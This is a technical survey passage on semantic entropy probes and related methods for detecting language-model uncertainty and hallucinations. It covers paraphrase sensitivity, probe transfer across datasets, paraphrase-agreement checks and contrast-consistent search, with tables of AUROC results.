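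Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generates paraphrases to expose such failures. In one of its tests, a single equivalent paraphrase made the answer fail for 34 percent of the questions, and at least one of five did so for 74 percent. The paraphrases that caused failures were similar in length and grammatical complexity to those that did not. Everyday rewordings, which are not designed to cause failures, probably change fewer answers.

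When a prompt is reworded, an SEP's score should change only if the semantic entropy changes. If the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.09, the score should rise too. A probe whose score stays the same looks stable but has missed a real change. If the score rises while the entropy stays at 0.80, the probe is reacting to the wording. Telling these cases apart requires sampling new answers for every wording.

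*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes a similar separation for a measure based on output probabilities, testing paraphrases and irrelevant text apart from missing or contradictory evidence. Ordinary paraphrases had little effect on the measure, but the order of the evidence in the prompt did affect it.

Labels can also flip when the wording stays the same. Suppose the model's true probabilities for three answers are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, which gives an entropy of 0.94. One set of ten samples might split 7-2-1, with an entropy of 0.80, and the next 5-3-2, with an entropy of 1.03, so a threshold between those two values would flip the label. A paraphrase test therefore also has to sample the original wording twice to measure how many labels flip by chance. When training on long answers from Llama 2 70B, Kossen and colleagues reduced the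 problem by dropping questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy. This helped slightly, but a probe in use still has to score such questions.

The grouping step can also change measured entropy. If an instruction invites extra details, the entailment model may put answers that give the same name into different groups, as in the Darwin example from the first section. This raises measured entropy even if the language model is no less certain of the name. An SEP trained on those labels could predict them accurately and still be detecting an effect of the template.

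*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains probes on high and low semantic entropy in a search agent, and notes that the signal may also reflect gaps or conflicts in the search results. Rewording a question could bring up different web pages and so change the entropy, even if the model's own knowledge stays the same.

### What Kossen and colleagues tested

The experiments used four question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open (real web searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Semantic entropy probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They performed only slightly worse when applied at the end of the question than at the end of the answer.

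Kossen and colleagues also tested how well SEPs identify wrong answers, comparing them with accuracy probes, which are linear probes trained on correctness labels. The two kinds of probe performed about equally well on the dataset used for training, but SEPs had the higher AUROC on unseen datasets for all the models. With short answers, the gain was 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini and 7.7 for Llama 2 7B, with standard errors of 1.3 to 3.5 points. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly worked better than either probe.

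The researchers suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts and labels that can be wrong. An accuracy probe may also learn features specific to one dataset, such as a topic on which the model does well.

Poor correctness labels may explain part of the SEP's advantage. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues labelled correctness by word overlap with a reference answer. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that correctness probes were better when trained on labels from a language-model judge than on word-overlap labels. On SciQ, one overlap measure agreed with a human annotator on 55 percent of answers, compared with 94 percent for the judge. For long answers, Kossen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and the SEP's advantage on Llama 2 70B was 2.2 points, compared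 with 7.9 for short answers. The smaller advantage fits this explanation, but answer length and the entailment model also changed.

SEPs also inherit the weaknesses of semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, while correctness probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. Average entropy was low for both correct (0.06) and incorrect (0.12) answers, so an SEP that accurately predicted semantic entropy would miss many of these errors.

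### What "robust" means in the title

The word "robust" in the paper's subtitle refers to SEPs' performance on new datasets, not on paraphrases. The instruction never varied within each setting. Every short-answer prompt began with "Answer the following question as briefly as possible", followed by five worked examples, and every long-answer prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence".

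Llama 2 70B answered under both instructions, so the researchers could have tested the short-answer probe on long answers, but they report no such test. There is some reason to expect a lower AUROC in that test, because the layers that worked best differed between the two settings. With short answers, AUROC rose towards the late layers, while with long answers it more often peaked in the middle. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly predict the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer's meaning.

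Mahaut and colleagues and Xia and colleagues ran the closest tests of rewording, but they used correctness probes. Neither result applies directly to SEPs, because an SEP has a different target and so probably a different weight vector *w*.

### Adding the answer to the prompt

One experiment did change the prompt while keeping the SEP fixed. TriviaQA comes with passages that make the answers easy to find. Kossen and colleagues normally leave these out, but here they put them before the questions and applied a probe that had never been trained on prompts with passages. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent. Its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, roughly equivalent to going from six equally common answers to between one and two. The probe's scores, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

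This is good evidence that the SEP can follow a real change in the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the score stays the same when the answers do. The passage also made the prompt longer and added a "Context:" label, and either could have changed the score. An irrelevant passage of the same length would have tested this, since the entropy should then stay high. The change in entropy was also far larger than most paraphrases would cause, so a probe could detect it and still miss a change from 0.80 to 1.09.

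The paper also does not explain why the baseline accuracy is 26 percent here, when it reports 64.8 percent elsewhere for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA with short answers. The two figures may come from different prompts or scoring rules.

### Yes-no questions

On BioASQ, the SEP for Llama 2 7B had a very high AUROC even in the early layers, where probes usually do poorly. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many yes-no questions. These questions allow few answers, so their entropy is usually low, and a probe can do well just by recognising them.

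This cue can be very strong. If every answer is either "yes" or "no", entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so with a threshold of 0.9 every such question counts as low-entropy. A model that says "yes" five times and "no" five times is guessing, but its entropy is still below the 0.80 of an open question on which seven of ten answers agree.

The form of a question can affect an SEP's score regardless of what information the model has. "Does aspirin thin the blood?" and "What effect does aspirin have on the blood?" are about the same fact, but the second allows many more answers. A higher score for the second would be correct, even though the model has the same information about aspirin in both cases. A stricter test would compare the first question with "Tell me whether aspirin thins the blood", which keeps the two possible answers but isn't phrased as a yes-no question. If the score rose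 and the semantic entropy did not, the probe would be relying on surface form.

### ProbeDrift: what helps a probe transfer

Two studies from 2026 provide the broadest evidence on how well uncertainty probes work on new data, but neither tests paraphrased questions or trains a probe on semantic entropy.

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) introduced ProbeDrift, a set of tests in which the training data differs more and more from the test data. They used it to train and evaluate over 2,000 probes, and measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio. This metric ranks answers by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones step by step and tracks the average quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0 and one that is worse than random scores below 0.

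The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B on three short-answer datasets. The probes are versions of SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's neural network, that take as input the hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens.

| Method | Same dataset | Mix of other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
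| Probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Answer probability (no training) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Training data strongly affected the middle-layer probe, which scored 0.46 after training on a mix of other datasets but only 0.26 after training on a single dataset from the same task. This affects how to read the SEP results, because Kossen and colleagues describe their transfer test in two ways. In a figure caption, they train each probe on every dataset except the test set, while in the appendix they train it on one dataset and test it on the others. The appendix version, which covers the summary results, is the harder test.

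The choice of layer and the choice of token both made little difference on familiar data but a large difference elsewhere. Across six models, a probe on the average of the answer's tokens scored 0.59 on familiar data and 0.20 after training on another task, while a probe on the last answer token scored 0.57 and 0.08. When Stacey and colleagues used only the prompt, its last token worked better than the average of all its tokens on familiar data, but neither transferred well to another task.

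For its two 7B models, the SEP paper used a single token and the last five of 32 layers, and both choices transferred worse in ProbeDrift. Kossen and colleagues picked the layers by their performance on familiar data, where poor transfer would hardly show. Their accuracy probes for the same models used earlier layers, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain why those probes did worse than the SEPs. An SEP trained on averaged middle-layer states might transfer better still, but nobody appears to have tried it.

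Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes still worked on the new datasets after retraining, so the hidden states had kept the information even though the old probes failed. A new template could cause the same kind of failure, but ProbeDrift doesn't isolate the template's effect because its shifts combine changes in task, subject, difficulty and answer length.

### Training signals and Hybrid Back-Off

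Stacey and colleagues compare probes trained on two measures of correctness: AlignScore, which uses a small model to score an answer's factual consistency with a reference, and the verdict of a language-model judge. For short answers, the choice of training signal made little difference when the probes were tested against AlignScore. For long medical answers, a probe trained on the judge's verdicts scored 0.69 when tested against those verdicts but −0.08 against AlignScore. The probe had learned to predict what the judge marks as correct. An SEP could similarly learn to predict how the entailment model used in training groups answers, so a paraphrase test should check the groups with a second method.

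ProbeDrift includes semantic entropy only as a baseline computed from sampled answers. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.51, below the middle-layer probe on familiar data (0.63) but above it in all four other settings, because sampling does not depend on training data. This supports semantic entropy as a target for unfamiliar questions, if an SEP can still predict it there. On long answers, semantic entropy scored only 0.04, so even an SEP that reproduced it exactly would be almost useless with AlignScore as the grader.

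Hybrid Back-Off, the last row of the table, combines the probe with the probability the model gives its answer. It measures how far a question's hidden state lies from the training data and ranks that distance among the training examples, from *R* = 0 (nearest) to *R* = 1 (farthest). The weight on answer probability is *R* + 0.5, capped at 1, and the probe gets the rest, so the probe has no influence once *R* reaches 0.5.

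Hybrid Back-Off could limit the harm from an unfamiliar template, because its score relies on answer probability alone if the template moves all hidden states far from the training data. But Xia and colleagues found that answer probability also changes with the instruction, so the combined score may not be stable. Hybrid Back-Off also brings no benefit on long answers, where answer probability performs no better than chance.

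### Changes of instruction in the factorised study

Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of probe input, including hidden states, attention patterns and output probabilities, on five models and seven datasets. Their probes predict correctness, and semantic entropy is again only a baseline, computed from five sampled answers per question.

Unlike ProbeDrift, the study by Srey and colleagues changes the instruction. On multiple-choice questions, they asked the model to give only the final answer, to write one sentence of reasoning first, or to think step by step. Asking for reasoning did not lower accuracy, but it often made probes worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning recovered part of the loss. Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds formulaic words but little information about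 correctness. Removing text that did not contribute to the reasoning, or using only the reasoning tokens, gave mixed results.

These instructions ask the model to do different things, so they go well beyond rewording. In this comparison, the instruction is also part of how researchers collect training data. The comparison does not show how a probe trained under one instruction performs under another.

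When the study transfers probes between dataset types, the prompt template changes too. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA share one prompt, while the multiple-choice and yes-no datasets have their own instructions and answer formats. With Qwen3 8B, a probe on the last token's hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.79 when tested on another dataset of the same type and 0.60 on a dataset of a different type. Part of that difference could come from the prompt. Running all the datasets with several shared templates would show how much.

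Srey and colleagues also used token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Unlike semantic entropy, it also rises when the model is choosing between phrasings of the same answer. A probe with token entropy as its only input transferred badly. Its AUROC was 0.39 on datasets of the same type and 0.42 on other types, so its ranking tended to be backwards. A probe with a single input can learn little more than whether a high value is good or bad, which can differ between datasets. Combining token entropy with two measures of how much the hidden states vary across layers worked much better, and gave the highest AUROC of all on other types of dataset, at 0.75. These results show that token entropy can be a useful input, but not whether semantic entropy is a good label.

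### Directions that differ between datasets

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a separate linear correctness probe for each of 16 datasets, covering facts, science, mathematics and programming. Most of the probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, although they should have pointed in similar directions if the model had a single internal signal of uncertainty. A probe typically worked on its own dataset and was close to guessing on others, though probes transferred well among the mathematics datasets and among some of the factual ones.

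Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several types of uncertainty. The angles alone are weak evidence for this, because two different weight vectors can give similar scores when the features they use are correlated. The poor transfer is stronger evidence, but they measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a uniform shift in the scores on a new dataset could explain part of it.

The datasets also differ in format, so a direction that appears specific to a kind of knowledge may be partly specific to a kind of prompt. Kossen and colleagues' transfer results weakly suggest that SEP directions, which are trained on entropy, vary less, but the paper did not compare the directions. To test this without changing the subject matter, one could train SEPs on the same questions under several templates, then compare their weight vectors and their AUROC across templates.

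## Checks that compare answers across rephrasings

A semantic entropy probe learns from repeated answers to one wording of each question, so its training gives it no information about how the model would answer a paraphrase. Asking the question in several ways and comparing the answers tests this directly. This check takes far more compute than a probe, but it doesn't need hidden states or an answer key, and its result can be compared with the probe's score.

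### The procedure

*SAC3* (2023) describes an early version of this check, which prompts a language model to write several questions equivalent to the original, then asks it whether each one is equivalent and drops those that are not. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) instead has the model rewrite a rejected paraphrase until a version passes. The model under test then answers every wording, once or several times, and a judge model groups the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

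The last step is to measure agreement. Suppose four of five wordings lead to "politician" and one to "soldier". Six of the ten pairs of answers match, so the agreement rate is 0.6. The entropy of the five answers is 0.50 nats. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) subtracts such an entropy from 1 to get a confidence score.

Many of a model's answers can change across prompts even when its accuracy stays nearly the same. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompts around multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options. On the medical question set Med-HALT, GPT-NeoX 20B's accuracy stayed within about half a point of 29 percent, but its answer changed at least once on 52 percent of the questions.

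### Disagreement within and between wordings

Suppose a model answers *K* wordings of a question, *p*ᵢ is the distribution of its answers to wording *i*, and *p̄* is the average of these distributions. The entropy of all the answers together then splits into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p*ᵢ) + [*H*(*p̄*) − (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p*ᵢ)]

The sum is the average entropy within a wording, and the bracketed term comes from differences between wordings. The bracketed term is never negative, because the entropy of a mixture of distributions cannot be lower than the average of their entropies. It is zero only when every wording produces the same distribution.

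The table shows three invented cases with two wordings, two possible answers and the same total entropy, ln 2 or 0.693.

| Share of "politician", wording 1 | Share of "politician", wording 2 | Total | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

In the top row, an accurate SEP would give low entropy for either wording. Each result is correct for its own wording, but neither shows that the answers disagree. If "politician" is the right answer, a perfect P(IK) probe would give 1 for one wording and 0 for the other, so either score alone would look decisive. In the middle row, both probes would indicate uncertainty with either wording.

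*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases where a model gives a wrong answer with high probability and low semantic entropy, even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Rephrasing the question might produce the right answer, but uncertainty measured only on the original wording would not reveal the error.

Papers name the two parts differently. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, call the part between wordings "epistemic" (due to the model's limitations) and the part within them "aleatoric" (due to chance or the input). *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) reverses these names. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why both conventions exist. Disagreement between models usually counts as epistemic, but disagreement between clarifications of an ambiguous question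 reflects the question itself. The two parts also don't fully separate the causes of uncertainty, since an ambiguous prompt can increase the variety of answers even to a single wording, as *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) points out.

Separating entropy within wordings from entropy between them requires several answers per wording. With only one answer per wording, the two answers in the middle row of the table would differ half the time. The calculation would then give zero entropy within wordings and 0.693 between them, the same as in the top row.

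### Spreading the same number of answers over more wordings

Cox and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of answers is more informative when the answers come from several paraphrases of a question. They drew 6 or 12 answers per question from GPT-3.5, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Their uncertainty score is the variance of vectors representing the answers' meanings. Much like entropy, it splits into a part within paraphrases and a part between them. The table shows how well the total variance separates right from wrong answers. The metric is AUROC, which measures ranking, although the paper calls it "calibration".

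| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA: AUROC | Natural Questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

On TriviaQA, six answers to six paraphrases were more informative than twelve answers to one phrasing. Paraphrasing also raised the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy, from 0.756 to 0.803 with six answers. Raising the sampling temperature increased AUROC too, but, unlike paraphrasing, it lowered accuracy.

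The benefit depended on the model. With twelve answers, going from one paraphrase to six raised the AUROC of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base version, which was not trained on human feedback, gained less than 0.01 on either dataset. Cox and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the model more dependent on phrasing. If so, a measurement from one wording would miss more in a chat model than in its base version, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

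Cox and colleagues also estimate what share of the uncertainty is due to prompt sensitivity:

ρ = (*U*ₑ + ε) / (*U*ₜ + 2ε)

Here *U*ₑ is the variance between paraphrases, *U*ₜ is the total variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Even if wording had no effect, chance differences between small samples would make this ratio about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers per paraphrase. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the chance level is 16.7 percent. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 34.0 percent for the base model and 38.0 percent for the chat model.

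These figures probably overstate prompt sensitivity. When all twelve answers to a question are identical, both variances are zero and the formula gives ε/2ε, or 50 percent. If the reported figure is an average over questions, it would be 33 percent when half of the questions have identical answers and wording has no effect on the rest. That is almost the same as the base model's ratio. A chat model that repeats itself more often would get a higher ratio for the same reason. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, the chance level is also 50 percent, so identical answers do not raise the average above chance. In that setup, the ratios are only 52.8 percent for the base model and 53.5 percent for the chat model. The AUROC gains do not depend on this formula, so they are stronger evidence that wording matters.

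### How the answers are grouped

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, combine paraphrasing with a more careful method of grouping answers. They generate three paraphrases, discard any that are too similar to the original or too different from it, and sample eight answers to each. The grouping method uses exact matches, similarity of meaning and entailment, then corrects borderline cases. The score is the entropy of all 24 answers pooled, so it does not separate variation within each paraphrase's answers from variation between paraphrases.

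They tested the two changes separately on 500 questions from each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | Paraphrases only | Better grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| SQuAD without passages, Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
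| SQuAD without passages, Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD with passages, Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passages, Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |

Better grouping helped in all six settings, while paraphrasing alone helped in three and hurt in three. With better grouping, paraphrasing added about 0.05 for Qwen on questions without passages and almost nothing elsewhere. Paraphrasing alone may sometimes hurt because differently worded questions elicit differently worded answers, which a weak grouping method wrongly counts as disagreement. Using agreement to check a probe would run into the same problem, since a grouping error would make a confident probe appear to miss real uncertainty.

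### Why disagreement is a warning sign

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical reason for comparing paraphrases. They simplify the model to a function *f̂* that approximates a true function *f*\*, each returning a single number. A perfect paraphrase changes the input only in directions that leave *f*\* unchanged. For small random changes of this kind with standard deviation σ,

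Var(*f̂*) / σ² ≈ ‖∇*f̂*‖² sin² θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients of *f̂* and *f*\*, the directions in which each function rises fastest. If the two gradients line up, paraphrasing causes almost no variance. A large variance means that *f̂* depends on features that should not matter. But if *f̂* equals *f*\* plus 5, it also has zero variance and is always wrong. The result therefore justifies treating disagreement as a warning, but not treating agreement as evidence that an answer is right.

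Their practical method uses the original question and nine paraphrases, with repeated answers to each. It compares how similar the questions are to one another with how similar their answers are:

score = −Σ *P*(*x*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ) ln *P*(*x*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ)

*P*(*x*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ) is the probability that a random walk starting at answer *i* ends at question *i*. The walk moves at random to an answer with a similar meaning, switches to the question that produced it, and then moves at random to a similar question. If every pair of the ten questions has a similarity of 0.9, the score is 2.30 when all the answers are identical and 2.43 when they are all unrelated. If the questions are exact copies, the score is 2.30 in both cases, so the method needs paraphrases that differ noticeably.

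With GPT-3.5, this score had the highest AUROC on all five datasets, from 0.695 on mathematics problems to 0.788 on TriviaQA. It beat the best existing method by 0.132 on MMLU (0.780 against 0.648), but by only 0.014 to 0.054 on the other four datasets, which is small given reported uncertainties of about 0.05. With only one answer per wording, its AUROC on MMLU fell to 0.604, so its lead there depended on repeated answers. These comparisons change both the set of wordings and the scoring formula, so they do not isolate the benefit of paraphrasing.

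Song and colleagues got even higher AUROCs with an algorithm that replaces or deletes keywords. But some of its replacements are broader or narrower terms, which can change the question's meaning. *Hallucination-R1* likewise treats paraphrase generation as a trade-off between consistent meaning and diversity.

### Errors that persist under every wording

A model can be wrong under every wording of a question. Kim and colleagues estimated how often this happens by testing 30 paraphrases of each question with up to four instructions and five sampling settings, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The "semantic illusions" described earlier are errors that disappear under at least one of these conditions, while a "confabulation" is an error that persists under all of them without the model ever expressing uncertainty.

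With ten paraphrases and three plain instructions, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations, and the model expressed uncertainty about the other 2 percent. Adding the fourth instruction, which allows the model to say "I don't know", reduced confabulations to 4 percent and raised expressed uncertainty to 32 percent. So for most of the persistent errors, at least one prompt led the model to express uncertainty.

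These categories do not correspond exactly to entropy between wordings. A question counts as a confabulation if the model gets it wrong every time, even if the wrong answers vary. One correct answer among hundreds of attempts is enough to make it a semantic illusion, and that answer could be a lucky guess. If each of 30 paraphrases had an independent 5 percent chance of eliciting the right answer, 79 percent of such questions would count as semantic illusions. However, Kim and colleagues found that the labels changed little beyond about ten paraphrases.

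They then ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on the original wording alone, with higher scores meaning that a hallucination was more likely. Under the labels from the plain instructions, the average score was 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions, and the detectors missed about a third of each. Under the labels that include the fourth instruction, both averages were 0.42, but the detectors missed 50 percent of the remaining confabulations and 36 percent of the semantic illusions. Results varied widely between detectors, so the averages do not firmly establish a relation between persistence and confidence. When asked to give their confidence as a number, models from several families also reported high confidence in wrong answers.

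Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use internal states detected the most confabulations. They also detected more confabulations than semantic illusions, however many paraphrases the researchers used for labelling. Some of these methods combine internal states with other signals, so the advantage may not come from the internal states alone. This is still the closest existing comparison between internal readings and how answers vary across rephrasings.

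*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) tested a probe on a related kind of error, where the model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples from a single wording. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46 on the repeated ones. Semantic entropy measures variation between answers, so selecting errors that did not vary almost guaranteed the low figure. A nonlinear probe trained on correctness dropped less, from 0.92 to 0.79, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that agreement between answers did not provide. Some of the repeated errors might still change under a paraphrase, but the experiment did not test this.

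Such errors are more common on some datasets than on others. In the study by Ganesh and colleagues, GPT-NeoX 20B changed its answer on 23 percent of TruthfulQA questions, less than half the share on Med-HALT, although it was even less accurate on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, which a model may repeat however it is prompted.

Misleading context can also change answers that are correct and perfectly consistent. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. Misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced accuracy on these questions to 33.8 percent. A paraphrase check would not test for this, because such context adds information.

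### When a paraphraser settles an ambiguity

Answers can also agree only because of how the question was paraphrased. "When did the team win the championship?" could refer to many teams, but a language model asked to paraphrase it may name the same team in every version. The answers will then agree, even though the original question has no single answer.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on questions about images, using a small Qwen vision-language model and trying to detect ambiguous questions from disagreement among the answers. Editing individual words without interpreting the question gave an AUROC of 0.708. Paraphrasing with a language model gave 0.637, and resampling answers to the original question gave 0.644. Paraphrasing was only slightly worse than resampling, so most of the gap between word edits and paraphrases comes from the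 benefit of the edits. But paraphrasing gave lower measured uncertainty on ambiguous questions than resampling did, as one would expect if the paraphraser had settled some of the ambiguities.

Fixed editing rules also worked better when a program applied them than when a language model did, with AUROCs of 0.755 and 0.715 respectively on the same image questions. In an error analysis with a Gemma model, the rule-based method still missed 164 ambiguous questions. Most of them contained an unclear reference, and in many cases the model kept giving the same one or two answers.

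If a probe gives high uncertainty on an ambiguous question but all the paraphrases produce the same answer, the probe will look wrong even though it may be right. Including repeated answers to the original wording in the check would help reveal such cases.

### Using agreement to check or train a probe

No published study appears to have compared a probe's scores with how consistently the model answers paraphrases of the same question, or used that consistency as a training label, though both would be straightforward.

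A developer could compare the probe's score on the original question with the two parts of the answer entropy. If the score indicates high confidence but the entropy between wordings is high, the score should not be applied to other phrasings. This result does not prove that the probe is faulty. To show that, the developer would need to compare scores and answers for each wording.

A probe score that indicates uncertainty is harder to interpret when the model gives the same answer to every rephrasing. The probe may have detected an error that the model repeats each time, the paraphraser may have removed an ambiguity in the original question, or the probe may be reacting to irrelevant features of the prompt. Correctness labels would identify the repeated errors, and a review of the paraphrases would identify the ambiguities.

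For training, the developer could combine the answers to all wordings of a question, label their total entropy high or low, and give that label to the hidden state from every wording. Paraphrases would then always share a label, whereas an ordinary SEP can receive opposite labels for them. In the top row of the earlier table, the probe would have to learn to report uncertainty for both wordings, although the model answers each with certainty. That is possible only if the hidden state for one wording contains some information about how the model would answer the others. All wordings of a question would also have to be in the same set, training or test, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising the question.

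Most of the extra computation would be in training. With 2,000 questions, five wordings of each and four answers per wording, the model would generate 40,000 answers, twice as many as for an SEP trained on ten answers per question. Like an ordinary SEP, this probe would learn to score persistent errors as certain. The probe that Tan and colleagues trained on correctness could still detect some repeated errors, but a probe trained on agreement alone could lack that ability.

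## Training on several templates and averaging over them

Comparing answers across rephrasings can reveal that a probe's score depends on the wording, but it doesn't make the score steadier. To try to make it steadier, a developer can train one probe on many templates, add a training penalty when paraphrases of the same question score differently, or average the probe's scores over several templates when using it. The two training changes still need only one pass through the model per reading, while averaging over *K* templates needs *K* passes. Most of the evidence comes from early work on truth probes, much of it on probes trained without labels, so it applies only partly to P(IK).

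### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained truth probes on 8 to 13 templates per dataset. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels. It turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", of which exactly one is true. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then fits a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, minimising the average over all pairs of

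[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25. The final score is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, here 0.85. The loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

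They subtracted the averages separately for each template, which removes each template's common offset without labels, much like the mean shifting that Xiao and colleagues applied to translated questions. For P(IK), subtracting the averages would also remove any justified drop in scores.

Across five models, the accuracy of CCS averaged 71.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between prompts. When the models answered directly, accuracy was 62.8 percent and the standard deviation 6.9 points. Correcting the models' bias towards particular answers changed these figures to 67.2 percent and 6.1 points. Logistic regression trained with labels had a standard deviation of only 2.4 points. Burns and colleagues conclude that CCS halves prompt sensitivity. But they compared CCS with the models' own answers, so their result doesn't show whether training a probe on many templates makes it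 less sensitive than training it on one. They also tested on the training templates, so the result doesn't show how accurate the probe would be on a new one.

Other results suggest that the number of templates mattered little. In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one prompt per dataset and tested it on all of them. It often did well, even with few examples. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) compared one template with several and found no major effect. A single template was slightly worse for some combinations of model and dataset and slightly better for others.

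### Irrelevant features in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss is not specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether its text contains the word "banana", a probe has zero loss if it outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them.

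"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that CCS probes can learn to detect something other than the correct answer. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and half ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, many probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompts instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

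Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that a word added to both halves of a contrast pair doesn't cancel out because models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana". Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain that CCS then favours the added word because its confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary most, whatever causes the variation. On five datasets where CCS worked well, with accuracies of 87 to 100 percent, the confidence term alone gave 81 to 100 percent and the consistency term alone gave 60 to 70 percent. CCS may therefore find a different feature when truth is not the most prominent one in the data.

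Cluster-Norm is meant to remove distracting features before training. It averages the two hidden states of each contrast pair, which should cancel the information about truth, and groups the pairs by these averages. It then normalises each group separately, much as Burns and colleagues did for each template, but without requiring prior information about which prompts belong together. In the random-word experiment with Mistral 7B, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77. It raised the accuracy of a related method, which uses the direction of greatest variance in the differences between paired states, from 0.51 to 0.81. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94.

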